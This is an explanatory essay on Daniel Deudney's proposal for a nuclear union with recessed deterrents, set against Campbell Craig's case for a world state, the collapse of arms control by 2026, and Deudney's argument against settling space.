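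The idea comes from the American writer Jonathan Schell, who built on a plan that the physicist Robert Oppenheimer helped to write in 1946. Under that plan, an international authority would run atomic plants in many countries. A government that seized the plants on its own soil would alert everyone else and gain no decisive lead.

The times in this illustration are invented, since Deudney gives no rebuilding times. A member called North breaks the rules. Once the other members find out, they take six days to agree on a response and then start rebuilding their own weapons, which takes any member 90 days.

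| What North does | Others find out | Others start rebuilding | North has weapons | Others have weapons | North's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opens its monitored site | Day 1 | Day 7 | Day 90 | Day 97 | 7 days |
| Builds weapons in a secret workshop | Day 60 | Day 66 | Day 90 | Day 156 | 66 days |
| Reveals bombs it had never declared | Day 0 | Day 6 | Day 0 | Day 96 | 96 days |

If North opens its monitored site, the others have almost three months to act before it has a weapon. They can cut off trade, charge North's leaders and urge its officers to disobey. They can also bomb the site with conventional weapons, but its defences against a nervous neighbour would work against them too. If all this fails, they will have weapons a week after North does. North gains little from that lead if the other sites are fortified well enough to survive its first few bombs.

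Because of the secret workshop, the others face a nuclear-armed North only 24 days after they start to rebuild. A longer rebuilding time would give them more warning but would not shorten North's lead, which depends on how quickly the others find out and agree.

If North has hidden finished bombs, slow rebuilding makes the honest members less safe. If they needed a year to rebuild instead of 90 days, North would be the only nuclear power for more than a year. The union therefore needs a very good inventory before it can safely slow rebuilding.

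### Would a race to rebuild be more dangerous?

A Carnegie Endowment study by George Perkovich, Fumihiko Yoshida and Michiru Nishida calls abolition "disarmed competition", a useful reminder that states would remain rivals. Thomas Schelling, an American economist who helped to found the theory of deterrence, thought a world without nuclear weapons could be more dangerous than the present one. In an essay quoted by First Things (2009), he predicted that perhaps a dozen or more countries would keep plans to rebuild their weapons at very short notice, and would have targets already chosen so that they could destroy one another's nuclear facilities. He wrote that "every crisis would be a nuclear crisis", because whoever built the first few bombs could coerce or attack the rest.

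The argument depends on a small lead mattering more when there are fewer warheads. Ten extra warheads would gain Russia almost nothing today, because the United States could still destroy it. If nobody had any, the first ten might be decisive. Europe's armies had a similar problem in 1914. German war plans depended on moving before Russia's slower army was ready, and Germany declared war two days after the tsar ordered a general mobilisation.

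Governments have often attacked rivals that were trying to build a bomb. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. Skeptic's *80 Years Since Nagasaki* quotes a statistical study by David Sobek, Dennis Foster and Samuel Robison, which found that between 1945 and 2001 a state's risk of attack rose as it got closer to having nuclear weapons. They explain that a weapons programme signals that the state intends to change its bargaining position. In Deudney's union, all members would have the same capacity to rebuild, so the capacity alone would not send that signal. Opening a site would send it, and Schelling worried about that moment.

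Bollfrass (2009), in *Freezer Burn, Part II*, wrote that Schelling's objection stems from the seemingly limitless power of nuclear weapons, which would make them irresistible in a major crisis. History gives some reason to doubt that a short nuclear monopoly is so valuable. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949, yet it could not stop Stalin from taking control of eastern Europe or blockading West Berlin. But President Truman did not want another war, and a ruler who had just broken a nuclear constitution might be less cautious.

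Deudney's design also differs from the world Schelling described. With foreign monitors at every site, members would not have to guess whether a rival had started to rebuild. The harder the sites are to destroy, the less anyone would gain by striking first. Wohlstetter set much the same condition for ordinary deterrence.

The two arrangements also fail in different ways. With missiles on alert, a false alarm could lead to thousands of nuclear explosions within hours. In the union it would lead to an inspection, or at worst to a race that began with a handful of bombs. Even if Schelling is right that crises would be more frightening in the union, Deudney could still be right that fewer people would die. Schelling's comparison also assumes that present arsenals are stable, and *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* finds tensions and even contradictions in his work on stability. His objection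 is strongest if the inventory is poor, because a member with hidden bombs would start the race with a decisive lead.

### The right to leave

Nuclear treaties already include the right to withdraw that Deudney wants. A country can leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty with three months' notice. North Korea announced in January 2003 that it was leaving and tested a bomb in October 2006. The United States gave six months' notice before it left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002.

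Hamilton based his warning about leagues that command only governments mainly on a Congress whose member states could disobey it by doing nothing. A ban on rebuilding weapons is easier to enforce, because a member has to act to break it and monitors may notice.

But the union would also need members to dismantle weapons and admit inspectors, and Hamilton's warning applies to both requirements. Russia and the United States missed the Chemical Weapons Convention's 2012 deadline for destroying their stocks. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in 2023, although nobody could have forced either of them. Syria joined the convention in 2013, hid part of its stock, and used nerve gas again in 2017. A right to leave would not have prevented or caused any of this. Such a right did not ruin the league that Hamilton was attacking either, since the Articles of Confederation had declared the American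 union perpetual.

Withdrawal would not be a faster way to rearm than cheating if the union required a year's notice and kept monitoring the site until the year was over. In the invented example above, North would then need a year and 90 days to rearm lawfully, but only 90 days if it cheated. The union could also copy a stricter rule from the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (the ban treaty). That treaty requires twelve months' notice, and a country that is in an armed conflict when the notice runs out cannot leave until the conflict ends.

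The right to leave would weaken the union in other ways. Once North had left, rearming would be legal, so the union's courts could not charge North's leaders, and North's officers would lose their legal grounds for refusing orders. One departure could also lead to others. If Russia left, the United States would probably follow, then China, then India and Pakistan. The restraint would last only as long as every major member preferred it to rearming. But a union without this right could keep an unwilling member only by force, as Lincoln kept the South, and nuclear states would be very unlikely to join such a union.

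### Arms control in late 2026

The nuclear powers are not negotiating even the early steps towards such a union. New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to its main limits after it expired, to leave time for talks. According to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), President Trump turned him down, and the treaty expired in February 2026 without a successor. The two countries' strategic arsenals now have no binding limits for the first time since 1972. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. Those months have passed, and no treaty negotiations have begun.

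The United States wants any new agreement to include China. China has rejected three-way talks since Trump first proposed them in 2019, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute put China's arsenal at about 600 warheads in early 2025, compared with more than 5,000 each for Russia and the United States. China's arsenal is growing quickly, however. China proposes instead that nuclear states promise one another not to use the weapons first. Deudney's identical sites would make China equal to the other two, so China might have more reason to accept them than Russia or the United States would.

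The Arms Control Association's *Trump, Xi, Putin Failing to Tackle the Nuclear Threat* (2026) warns of an unprecedented build-up by the United States, China and Russia. Each is developing new nuclear weapons for regional wars, and American work on missile interceptors makes cuts in offensive weapons harder. Only North Korea is known to have exploded a nuclear device since 1998, but American officials allege that China carried out a prohibited test in 2020, and Trump has threatened to resume testing "on an equal basis". The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has still not entered into force.

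At the Shenzhen summit, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping declared that nobody can win a nuclear war and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. According to the Korea Times, they set no timetable, and Putin said nobody would have to comply with the summit's decisions. Their countries, with Britain and France, have held a formal dialogue on nuclear matters since 2010 without tangible results on disarmament. The Arms Control Association wants all five to freeze the size of their nuclear forces, which would be a far smaller step than a full inventory of fissile material.

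Countries without nuclear weapons have gone further. allAfrica reports that the ban treaty, in force since 2021, has 75 members and 26 further signatories. None has nuclear weapons. The members' first review conference ended on 4 December 2026 with a declaration against "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence", according to Jiji Press's *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026). The members also agreed to set up a mechanism to help victims of nuclear weapons, but Arete News reports they put off creating a trust fund to pay for it.

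Deudney hopes that these countries will start the union's teaching and ceremonies among themselves, then invite and pressure the nuclear states to join. But the ban treaty conflicts with the recessed deterrent, because a nuclear state that joins the treaty must destroy its weapons facilities or convert them irreversibly, so it could not keep a site for rebuilding bombs. Either the treaty's members would have to accept such sites, or the nuclear states would have to disarm without them.

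## Would effective nuclear control require a world state?

Campbell Craig, a historian of American foreign policy at Cardiff University, agrees with Deudney that nuclear weapons have made anarchy among states intolerable. But he thinks only a world state, not a union like Deudney's, could get rid of these weapons. Both made their cases in the same 2019 issue of the *Journal of International Political Theory*. Its editors, Beardsworth and colleagues, introduced the articles as proposals for different political architectures.

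Craig's argument has four premises:

1. Nuclear weapons are small and easy to hide, and even a few can be decisive.
2. No nuclear power will give up its weapons unless it is almost certain that its rivals have given up theirs and cannot rebuild them.
3. Only a body with a monopoly of the weapons of war can provide that certainty.
4. A body with such a monopoly is a state.

Craig uses Alexander Wendt's definition of a world state, which requires a monopoly of force, acceptance by the people it governs, sovereignty, and the ability to act as a single agent. Craig concentrates on the monopoly of force. He argues that a world government without one could not make a nuclear power obey its laws, and that the two would eventually clash, resulting in war or the collapse of the government's authority.

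The argument that effective nuclear control requires a world state descends from Hobbes's argument for the sovereign, with armed states in place of frightened individuals. The American philosopher Gregory Kavka examined its general form in *Nuclear Weapons and World Government* (1987) and named it the "Nuclear World Government Argument".

The Hobbesian argument for a world state depends on how closely nuclear states resemble Hobbes's individuals. In both cases, the weak can kill the strong. But a state with missile submarines can retaliate even after a devastating attack, which gives it a way to deter attack that individuals lack. The analogy may show that nuclear states need some common power to enforce rules. Showing that one body must hold all of that power also requires Hobbes's separate claim that sovereignty is indivisible.

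### The plans of 1945 and 1946

Craig relies more on history than on Hobbes. After the bombing of Hiroshima, many scientists and several senior American officials wanted to put atomic energy under international control. Bohr had urged this since 1944, and Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, took up the cause. In January 1946 the State Department set up a committee under the diplomat Dean Acheson. Its advisers, led by the public administrator David Lilienthal, wrote most of the Acheson-Lilienthal report, which appeared in March.

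The advisers did not trust inspection alone, because they expected inspectors to miss things in plants that rival governments ran. They therefore proposed an international authority that would control the world's uranium and operate every dangerous plant itself. The United States would hand over its materials, factories and knowledge in stages.

The Soviet Union would have had to open its territory to officials who came mostly from the West and stop its own atomic work, while the Americans still had their bombs. Craig writes that Stalin would never have agreed to this "in a million years".

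In February 1946 a radio reporter revealed that Soviet agents had been stealing atomic secrets. President Truman and his advisers feared that they might give up the bomb and then discover that the Soviet Union had secretly built one. According to Craig, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed forces, held that even a "99% guarantee" against cheating was not good enough.

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present a plan, which he announced at the United Nations on 14 June 1946. Baruch made the terms stricter. The United States would hand over nothing until a full inspection system was working. The Security Council would punish any country caught with an atomic project, and no member could veto the punishment. Washington knew that the Soviet Union had such a project, and Stalin was aware of this. Craig concludes that the plan allowed the United States to blame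 Moscow for a failure the Americans expected, though historians still argue about whether Baruch was sincere.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed instead that states destroy their bombs first and work out controls afterwards. In July the United States, which had about nine bombs at the time, tested two in the Pacific. On 30 December the UN Atomic Energy Commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it then stalled in the Security Council.

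Craig infers that neither government would disarm permanently under anything weaker than an authoritative world government. The episode is good evidence for his second premise, but it also counts against his solution. The Baruch Plan, with international control of the mines and no veto on punishing violations, came closer to a world government than anything else a great power has formally proposed. Stalin refused it largely because he expected Americans to run it, and Craig thinks Washington would have accepted such a body only if the United States was in charge. Since the two governments could not agree on control of nine bombs, they are unlikely to have agreed on who should command a world army.

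In their remark, the chiefs were comparing the plan with an American monopoly of the bomb, which no longer exists. The alternative now is mutual deterrence, which does not offer a 99 percent guarantee either. If the chance of nuclear war is only 0.1 percent a year, the chance of avoiding it falls below 99 percent in just over ten years. A general responsible for one country might still prefer a danger he knows to one that depends on a rival's honesty.

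### Morgenthau's change of mind

Hans Morgenthau originally opposed a world state. In the late 1940s he called it a "totalitarian monster", because he thought force could not hold together people who shared no loyalties or idea of justice. He argued that putting everyone under one government would not guarantee peace, citing a count by the political scientist Quincy Wright in which 28 percent of the 278 wars between 1480 and 1941 were civil wars.

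Hydrogen bombs, long-range missiles and the crises over Berlin and Cuba changed his view. In 1957 he told a Senate subcommittee that effective general disarmament amounted to setting up a world government. By the early 1960s he was writing that the nuclear threat pointed to "the merger of all national sovereignties into one world state".

Morgenthau saw no way to achieve effective nuclear control. He thought states arm because they compete for power, so the superpowers would have to settle their contest before they could disarm. He rejected the two alternatives, which were for the United States to disarm alone or for the West to conquer the Soviet Union. He recommended diplomacy and modest arms control in the meantime, then gave most of his attention to opposing the Vietnam War.

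Craig reports that Deudney attributes Morgenthau's hesitation to a fear of tyranny and an inability to imagine a world order that did not resemble a nation-state. Craig accepts the second point but not the first. Morgenthau's "monster" remark came long before his conversion, and by 1960 he treated tyranny as a problem for the designers of a world state, not as a reason to give up on one. In Craig's view, the Cold War stopped him.

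Later events raise a difficulty for this explanation. Morgenthau predicted in 1959 that the system that better met people's aspirations would win the contest, and by 1991 it more or less had. Yet no great power then proposed a world state. The lack of shared loyalty, which Morgenthau had noted in the 1940s, was probably an obstacle too.

### Is a world state coming anyway?

In *Why a World State Is Inevitable* (2003), Wendt argues that a world state will form whether or not anyone plans it. People and groups want others to recognize them as equals with rights of their own. Those who do not get this recognition fight for it, and better weapons make these fights more harmful for everyone. States respond by accepting common rules, then by giving up war among themselves, then by defending any member under attack. Wendt considers all these arrangements unstable, because a great power can still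 break the rules. As Craig explains in *The Resurgent Idea of World Government*, weaker societies would eventually have to choose between submitting to the strong and joining an authority able to restrain them. That authority could leave local cultures and politics alone as long as it prevented war. Wendt guessed that the process would take one or two centuries.

That may be too long, because at a risk of 1 percent a year, the chance of avoiding nuclear war for two centuries is only about 13 percent.

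The desire for recognition can also break states up. United Nations membership has reached 193, mostly because peoples under foreign rule wanted states of their own. Wendt could reply that these new states sought recognition from a common body, but they have mainly used that recognition to protect their independence.

In the interview *On Wells, World Government, and Our Possibly Dystopian Space Future*, Deudney (2016) adds that nuclear weapons make it necessary to leave anarchy but also block the usual routes to a larger state. In the past, such states formed when one group conquered its neighbours or several groups united against an outsider. Nuclear weapons make rivals easier to destroy but harder to conquer, and humanity as a whole has no outside enemy.

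Another critic, Vaughn Shannon, replied to Wendt in 2005 that calling a world state inevitable distracts from what people would have to do to make one possible. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security*, repeats the objection and suggests that Wendt may have chosen the word "inevitable" to provoke.

### Which premises does Deudney answer?

Deudney argues that a world government would not need an army, because it would have no foreign enemy. Craig once found this persuasive. In *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* he wrote that rulers use outside threats to justify conscription and martial law, and that no world government could plausibly do the same. By 2019 he was stressing a danger from inside. A body that has to stop its members from secretly building bombs needs some power over them, whether or not it has outside enemies. The American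 Civil War supports Craig, since a conflict among the states greatly enlarged the federal army. The lack of a foreign enemy removes one reason for a monopoly of force, but not the one Craig gives in his third premise.

Deudney also objects that nobody could escape or overthrow a world tyranny. Craig calls this concern "perfectly justifiable". It is a reason to fear a world state, but it does not show that nuclear control could work without one. If a world tyranny killed one person in six, the lowest estimate for the Khmer Rouge, about 1.4 billion people would die. A full nuclear war might kill 5 billion. Choosing between these risks would also require knowing how likely each is, which nobody knows.

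*Going Critical* (2019) addresses the premises more directly. In a passage that Craig quotes, Deudney writes that completed nuclear arms control would be "an exit from interstate anarchy" without a world state. Every state, even the strongest, would depend on the arms control regime for its security. Craig asks whether the United States would disarm if Russian and Chinese officials dominated the regime, and whether it could catch cheating without acquiring the powers of a state.

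Deudney, as quoted by Lewis-Jones, argues that states are "far more likely" to accept verified mutual reductions than to give a central body decisive military power. Nuclear states have signed several treaties for such reductions and none that would give a central body that power, which supports his view. But those reduction treaties left each side with thousands of weapons, so a little cheating hardly mattered. They therefore show little about how states would behave when their arsenals were close to zero.

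*Bounding Power* contains a proposal that helps with Craig's second question. Luis Cabrera, interviewing Deudney in 2016, described it as a global agency that could hold part of the launch codes for nuclear weapons and release that part only under agreed conditions. The agency could block a launch but not order one. It would restrain nuclear powers without having a monopoly of force, so it would not be a state by Wendt's definition. The restraint would weaken with time, however, because a government that physically holds a warhead can eventually replace the code lock.

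Craig and Deudney disagree most sharply about the ability to rebuild weapons. Craig thinks no member can be safe while another keeps that ability, whereas Deudney's recessed deterrent deliberately preserves it for everyone. Preserving it is Deudney's best reply to the second premise. The governments of 1946 refused to disarm "permanently and irretrievably", as Craig puts it, and Deudney's proposal does not require states to do so. A member that discovered cheating could rearm, so it could join with slightly less certainty.

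Craig's third premise combines two tasks, finding hidden bombs and responding to them. A monopoly of force does not help much with finding them. An army of any size could miss a warhead hidden in a cellar, and a union could have inspectors as good as a world state's. Deudney adds that fissile material gives off detectable radiation, though a little shielding makes highly enriched uranium hard to detect. A monopoly does help with the response, as the table shows.

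| Arrangement | Someone reveals ten hidden bombs | A tyrant controls the largest nuclear force |
|---|---|---|
| Present arsenals | The large nuclear powers can retaliate at once | Other nuclear powers can retaliate at once |
| Deudney's union | Nobody can retaliate with nuclear weapons until members rebuild | No ready force exists, and other members can rebuild if the tyrant does |
| World state with nuclear weapons | The world state can retaliate at once | Nobody can retaliate |

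Craig is therefore right that a world state would cope better with a member that had hidden finished weapons. It would do so by keeping the world's most dangerous force permanently ready under a single command.

A world state would not completely remove the danger of nuclear war either. Pavković (2015) raises the problem of secession in *Can a World State Remove the Threat of Nuclear Annihilation?*. When the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus had nuclear weapons on their soil. All three gave them up, but Russia was there to take the warheads and the United States helped pay for their removal. A world state that broke up would have no outside government to help. In an interview with E-International Relations, Craig says that people who reject world government should admit they accept "eventually exterminating ourselves". But if any lasting risk means eventual extermination,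 a world state with rebellious provinces would also lead to it.

### American rule under another name

Craig's other objection is about who would run Deudney's union. In a 2012 paper for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American research organisation, Deudney and Ikenberry urged the United States to promote democracy and work through global institutions to achieve a "worldwide triumph of the liberal vision". Craig argues that a liberal union would need enormous resources to establish, and that only the United States could supply them. He expects that Russia and China would see the union as American rule under another name and refuse to join, as Stalin did in 1946.

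If Russia and China stayed out, the union would need its own nuclear weapons and a central command to use them. It would then be one armed state facing others, much as the United States is today. Deudney could propose waiting for Russia and China to become liberal, but that conflicts with his warnings that the danger is urgent. Or the United States could seek nuclear superiority overwhelming enough to force them to join. Craig considers this the most logical way to reach an American-led order, though it would risk nuclear war and produce the hierarchy that Deudney opposes.

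The charge weakens the 2012 paper more than the later proposals. The union Deudney described in 2024 has no leading member, and countries without nuclear weapons would begin the work. In the 2016 interview he said the United States had in many ways gone from leading the reform of world order to being "its major obstacle". Lewis-Jones also thinks forecasts of lasting American dominance were wrong, since the country now faces two rivals of nearly equal strength. A union in 2026 would be less likely to fall under American control than Craig supposed, but it would have no obvious sponsor.

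A weaker form of the charge still holds. Deudney's design relies on judges who can rule against their own government and officers who can refuse its orders. China's courts answer to the Communist Party, and Russian judges rarely defy the president. Even if no American helped run the union, its rules would restrain governments with independent courts more than governments without them. China and Russia might object to changing their political systems, and the United States might object that their promises were less reliable than its own.

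Craig proposes a compromise in which the great powers together create a world state that is not necessarily liberal and that none of them controls. This would ask more of them than Deudney does, because they would have to give a common body the weapons it could use to coerce them. Craig admits in the E-International Relations interview that world government now seems "a total impossibility", but he thinks people should face what is logically necessary, however utopian it looks. That position is consistent, but he cannot then treat Russian and Chinese refusal as a decisive objection to the union and not to his own world state.

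### Doing without both

Many specialists want neither a world state nor a union. Payne (2023), who defends deterrence, argues that disarmament would first require "unprecedented, enduring cooperation among nations". If new institutions are supposed to produce that cooperation, it is unclear why hostile states would create them. This is a serious objection to both Craig and Deudney. Deudney can answer that cooperation grows in steps, as it did between Reagan and Gorbachev.

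Those steps have not lasted. HCSS (2024), a security research institute in The Hague, describes how the main arms control agreements collapsed one after another. One of these, the Open Skies Treaty, let countries fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory. The United States left it in 2020 and Russia in 2021. Deudney blames states for failing to maintain arms control, not arms control itself, but this does not help his case much because the same states would have to maintain his union.

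The Carnegie Endowment study by Perkovich and colleagues compares abolition with continued deterrence, both with and without measures to stabilise the competition. Stabilised competition would require much less of governments than Deudney's union, but they could still destroy each other within an hour.

Other critics doubt that institutions can create the community they need. In *The Illusion of World Government* (1949), the American theologian Reinhold Niebuhr argued that people obey laws mainly because their community accepts them as just, so a treaty cannot create a working world government. By about 1960, he, like Morgenthau, had concluded that nuclear weapons made world government logically necessary. Hedley Bull argued in *The Anarchical Society* (1977) that states can share law, diplomacy and rules without a government over them. On this view, strengthening the United Nations would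 be better than replacing it. But the Security Council's five permanent members all have nuclear weapons, and each can veto action against itself, a power Baruch wanted to remove.

Lewis-Jones, a doctoral researcher at Cardiff, asks why governments keep a system that could kill their own people. His answer draws on *ontological security*, a state's need for a stable sense of what it is. Jennifer Mitzen, a political scientist, argued in 2006 that a long rivalry can satisfy this need even while it puts the state in physical danger. On this account, nuclear states have come to define themselves partly by their weapons and their enemies. NATO, for example, declares that it will remain a nuclear alliance as long as nuclear weapons exist.

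He proposes replacing the American-led order with *common security*, an idea put forward in 1982 by an international commission under the Swedish politician Olof Palme. Rivals would seek safety together and recognise one another's equal right to survive. Liberal states would give up a practice that conflicts with their values, while illiberal states would remain great powers without having to become liberal. This proposal meets Craig's charge of American domination better than the 2012 paper did.

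Lewis-Jones argues more convincingly that deterrence is dangerous than that identity explains why states rely on it. He cites a war game, played fifteen times, in which the United States and China fought over Taiwan. Three of the games ended in a strategic nuclear exchange with hundreds of millions of casualties. He reasons that states which run such risks cannot be acting mainly to survive. But leaders may believe, as Waltz did, that disarming would be more dangerous. Ukraine gave up the nuclear weapons on its soil in the 1990s, and Russia invaded it in 2014 and 2022. A government concerned mainly with survival could conclude from this that it should keep its own weapons.

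Ideas like his have influenced policy before. Georgy Arbatov, a Soviet adviser who served on Palme's commission, helped bring common security into Gorbachev's thinking. But common security has no method of its own for finding hidden bombs or responding to a government that breaks its word. To supply one, its supporters would have to choose between something like Deudney's mutual restraints and something like Craig's monopoly.

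## The case against settling space

Deudney thinks a union of the whole planet could do without an army because it would have no outside enemy, but in *Dark Skies* (2020) he argues that settlers on other worlds could become one. In the book he attacks *space expansionism*, which he defines in Literary Hub's *The Argument Against Human Colonies in Space* as the belief that people can and should expand into space, and that doing so would greatly benefit humanity. According to a review by the planetary scientist Ian Crawford, Deudney divides space expansionism into three programmes. The military programme puts weapons in space or sends them through it. The habitat programme would build colonies, mines and huge orbital structures. The planetary security programme uses space to monitor treaties and the environment and to guard against asteroids. Deudney opposes the first two and supports the third.

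He applies the same theory, in which weapons and distance determine how badly people can hurt each other. Space changes both. Vehicles there meet almost no friction, so they can go much faster than anything on Earth. Height also helps an attacker. As Boston Review explains, a rocket must reach about 25,000 miles an hour to escape Earth's gravity, whereas a weapon sent from space to Earth falls.

### Did the Space Age make nuclear war more likely?

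According to a description of *Dark Skies* on the New Books Network, Deudney thinks the Space Age's main result has been to make nuclear war more likely. Long-range ballistic missiles leave leaders very little time to think, and his argument depends on counting them as space weapons, since they spend most of their flight in space. The same workshops also produced rockets for exploration and for war. *Space Security* recounts that a version of the American Redstone rocket launched the first US satellite in 1958, the same year the army deployed the Redstone in West Germany with a nuclear warhead.

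Kenneth Roy, an engineer who reviewed *Dark Skies*, objects that bombers, cruise missiles and torpedoes can deliver nuclear weapons without entering space. That is true, but a bomber takes hours to reach its target and can turn back. Al Globus, who advocates space settlement, makes a better objection in The Space Review's *Not so dark skies*. He compares blaming settlement for missiles to blaming the car industry for tanks, and points out that giving up settlement would not remove any missiles.

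Satellites have also made nuclear war less likely. Blount (2026), in *The Continued Entanglement*, describes how they removed an obstacle to arms control, the difficulty of checking compliance. The Soviet Union refused to let inspectors in, and American spy planes broke international law by flying over its territory. No country objected when Sputnik passed overhead in 1957, which helped to establish that satellites could legally fly where aircraft could not. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 relied on satellites to check compliance, and each side promised not to interfere with the other's. Since nobody could be sure which satellites were being used for this, the promise protected nearly all of them.

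The superpowers also accepted early-warning satellites as a peaceful use of space, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Reconsidering the Rules for Space Security*. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty banned nuclear weapons in orbit but not missiles that pass through space on their way to a target.

Deudney gives arms control much of the credit for human survival, but in a 2016 interview he warned that sensors can reveal too much. Missile submarines deter a first strike only while they stay hidden, and he saw growing signs that better computers and cheap underwater drones could find them.

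Missiles made nuclear war faster, but it is much harder to show that space technology made it more likely overall. Without missiles, the superpowers would have had to rely on bombers, which are easier to destroy in a surprise attack than missile submarines.

### The six dangers

Deudney lists six ways settling space would endanger humanity. Law & Liberty's *Should We Boldly Go?* gives his names for them, and The Space Review gives the severity of each.

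| Deudney's name | What he fears | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Malefic geopolitics | Wars between worlds, and later between species | Catastrophic |
| Natural threat amplification | Someone steers an asteroid into Earth | Catastrophic |
| Restraint reversal | Pressure from space leads governments to drop limits on nuclear weapons and other dangerous technologies | Serious |
| Hierarchy enablement | Threats from space push Earth towards a totalitarian world government | Serious |
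| Alien generation | Settlers become new species that may destroy humanity | Existential |
| Monster multiplication | Many more groups develop new technologies, and some cause disasters nobody foresaw | Existential |

Only the last two dangers, new species and unforeseen disasters, threaten extinction by themselves, and they are the hardest to assess. New species take a very long time to evolve unless people engineer them, which they could also do on Earth. Deudney adds that separate species could fight with germs that kill only the other side. A blogger reviewing *Dark Skies* replies that this danger is old, since smallpox devastated the Americas while Europeans had some immunity. Globus admits that unforeseen disasters are a danger but says people could have made the same complaint about flint arrowheads.

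Hierarchy enablement matters most to Deudney's larger theory because it would ruin the conditions for his union. In the 2016 interview he described three routes to such hierarchy. A state with enough weapons in orbit could dominate all others. Whoever controlled giant orbital structures could turn them into weapons, even if they were meant for peaceful use. If settlers became a threat, Earth's countries would unite and arm against them.

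Some strategists want to take the first route. Everett Dolman, in *Astropolitik* (2002), urged the United States to seize control of low Earth orbit and police it for everyone's benefit. McKenna's *In Search of Global Security* (2021) compares Dolman with Deudney. McKenna has some sympathy with Dolman's goal, since American rule might spread democracy, but expects rivals to resist and thinks the attempt could lead to the brink of war.

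Globus doubts that outside threats cause tyranny, arguing that totalitarian states did not face much more danger than countries that stayed free. This claim is questionable for the Soviet Union, which several foreign armies invaded in its first years. The two Koreas are a better example, because they threaten each other across one border and only the North is totalitarian. Roy adds that colonies could restrain a tyrannical world government, which would otherwise have no outside power to fear. This uses one of Deudney's own main objections to a world state against him. But a colony that needed supplies from Earth could not defy Earth's rulers for long.

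Deudney also expects tyranny inside the colonies. Settlers would depend on machines for air, so whoever ran the machines could control everyone, and one saboteur could kill the whole colony. He compares colonies to ships, which he says "are never governed as democracies". The blogger answers that eighteenth-century pirate ships were democratic. But settlers on Mars, unlike pirates, could not desert at the next port.

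### Turning an asteroid towards Earth

Anyone who can deflect an asteroid away from Earth can, in principle, also steer one toward it. In 1994 Carl Sagan and the astronomer Steven Ostro warned that this ability might be more dangerous than the asteroids themselves.

An asteroid one kilometre across, big enough to cause a global disaster, hits Earth about once in 500,000 years, a chance of 1 in 5,000 per century. Astronomers have already found about 95 percent of the near-Earth asteroids of that size, and none is due to hit in the next hundred years. The chance that an undiscovered one will hit in that time is therefore about 1 in 100,000. If the ability to move large asteroids made a deliberate strike even slightly more likely than that, people would be safer without it. Crawford's review accepts that if rival worlds live in anarchy, a deliberate strike within the next few centuries is almost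 certainly more likely than a civilisation-destroying natural one.

Globus points out that aiming an asteroid at Earth is much harder than deflecting one. Earth takes about seven minutes to travel its own width, so an asteroid on course to hit it will miss if it arrives a few minutes early or late. With ten years' notice, a push of about one centimetre a second is enough to cause a miss. Making an asteroid hit Earth when it would otherwise pass a million kilometres away takes a push more than 150 times as large, and the asteroid must arrive within those few minutes. NASA's only deflection test so far, in 2022, changed the speed of a small asteroid moon by about three millimetres a second.

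Globus also expects astronomers to notice any tampering with an asteroid years before an impact. He considers nuclear weapons better for almost any military purpose because they are smaller, easier to steer precisely and much easier to hide. His argument is convincing for a government that wants to win a war, but less so for a cult, or for a colony that wants to destroy Earth without harming itself. Milligan (2024), in *Is Space Expansion the Road to Dystopia?*, adds that defenders could use the same technology to push the asteroid away, so the worst danger might be temporary.

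Sagan thought nobody should develop asteroid deflection technology before there was a world government. Deudney would give it to a consortium of spacefaring states and forbid any state or company to develop it alone. The New Atlantis prefers Deudney's plan, because a world government could threaten disobedient countries with asteroids, whereas a consortium's members would probably obstruct one another. Deudney recommends the same kind of shared authority for nuclear weapons. McKenna objects that no agreement can guarantee that a member won't break away in a crisis.

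Since a natural impact is unlikely, there is good reason to finish the search for asteroids before building anything powerful enough to move a large one. Comets are an exception, because a new one from the outer solar system could leave too little time to build a defence.

### Does distance protect?

Deudney's *Dark Skies* describes a future "solar archipelago" of inhabited worlds, much like Earth when oceans kept its peoples apart. His theory holds that those peoples had little to fear from each other because they were out of reach. He must therefore show that weapons would overcome the much greater distances in space. According to Law & Liberty, he expects attack to be far easier than defence there.

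Anders Sandberg, a Swedish researcher who studies the long-term future, disagrees in the interview *Anders Sandberg on war in space, whether civilizations age*. He says a missile fired at Mars would take months to arrive, and its target could move in the meantime. He sees the real danger in Earth orbit, where everything is close together and moving fast. In 2021, China accused SpaceX of flying two satellites too close to its space station, according to *An Inflection Point for Space* in Issues in Science and Technology.

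With months of warning, a war between Mars and Earth would be more like one between marching armies than one fought with missiles, although Earth cannot move out of the way. But the warning time depends on the engines. Roy exaggerates when he calls a spacecraft the size of a space shuttle, travelling at a tenth of the speed of light, a "planet killer". A 100-tonne craft at that speed would carry the energy of about 11,000 megatons of TNT, several times that of all existing nuclear weapons but roughly a ten-thousandth of that of the impact that killed the dinosaurs. More importantly, it could get from Mars to Earth in half an hour when the planets are closest, about as long as a missile takes between Russia and the United States. The fastest spacecraft so far has reached less than a thousandth of the speed of light, so Sandberg is right about present rockets, though Deudney could be right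 about much later ones.

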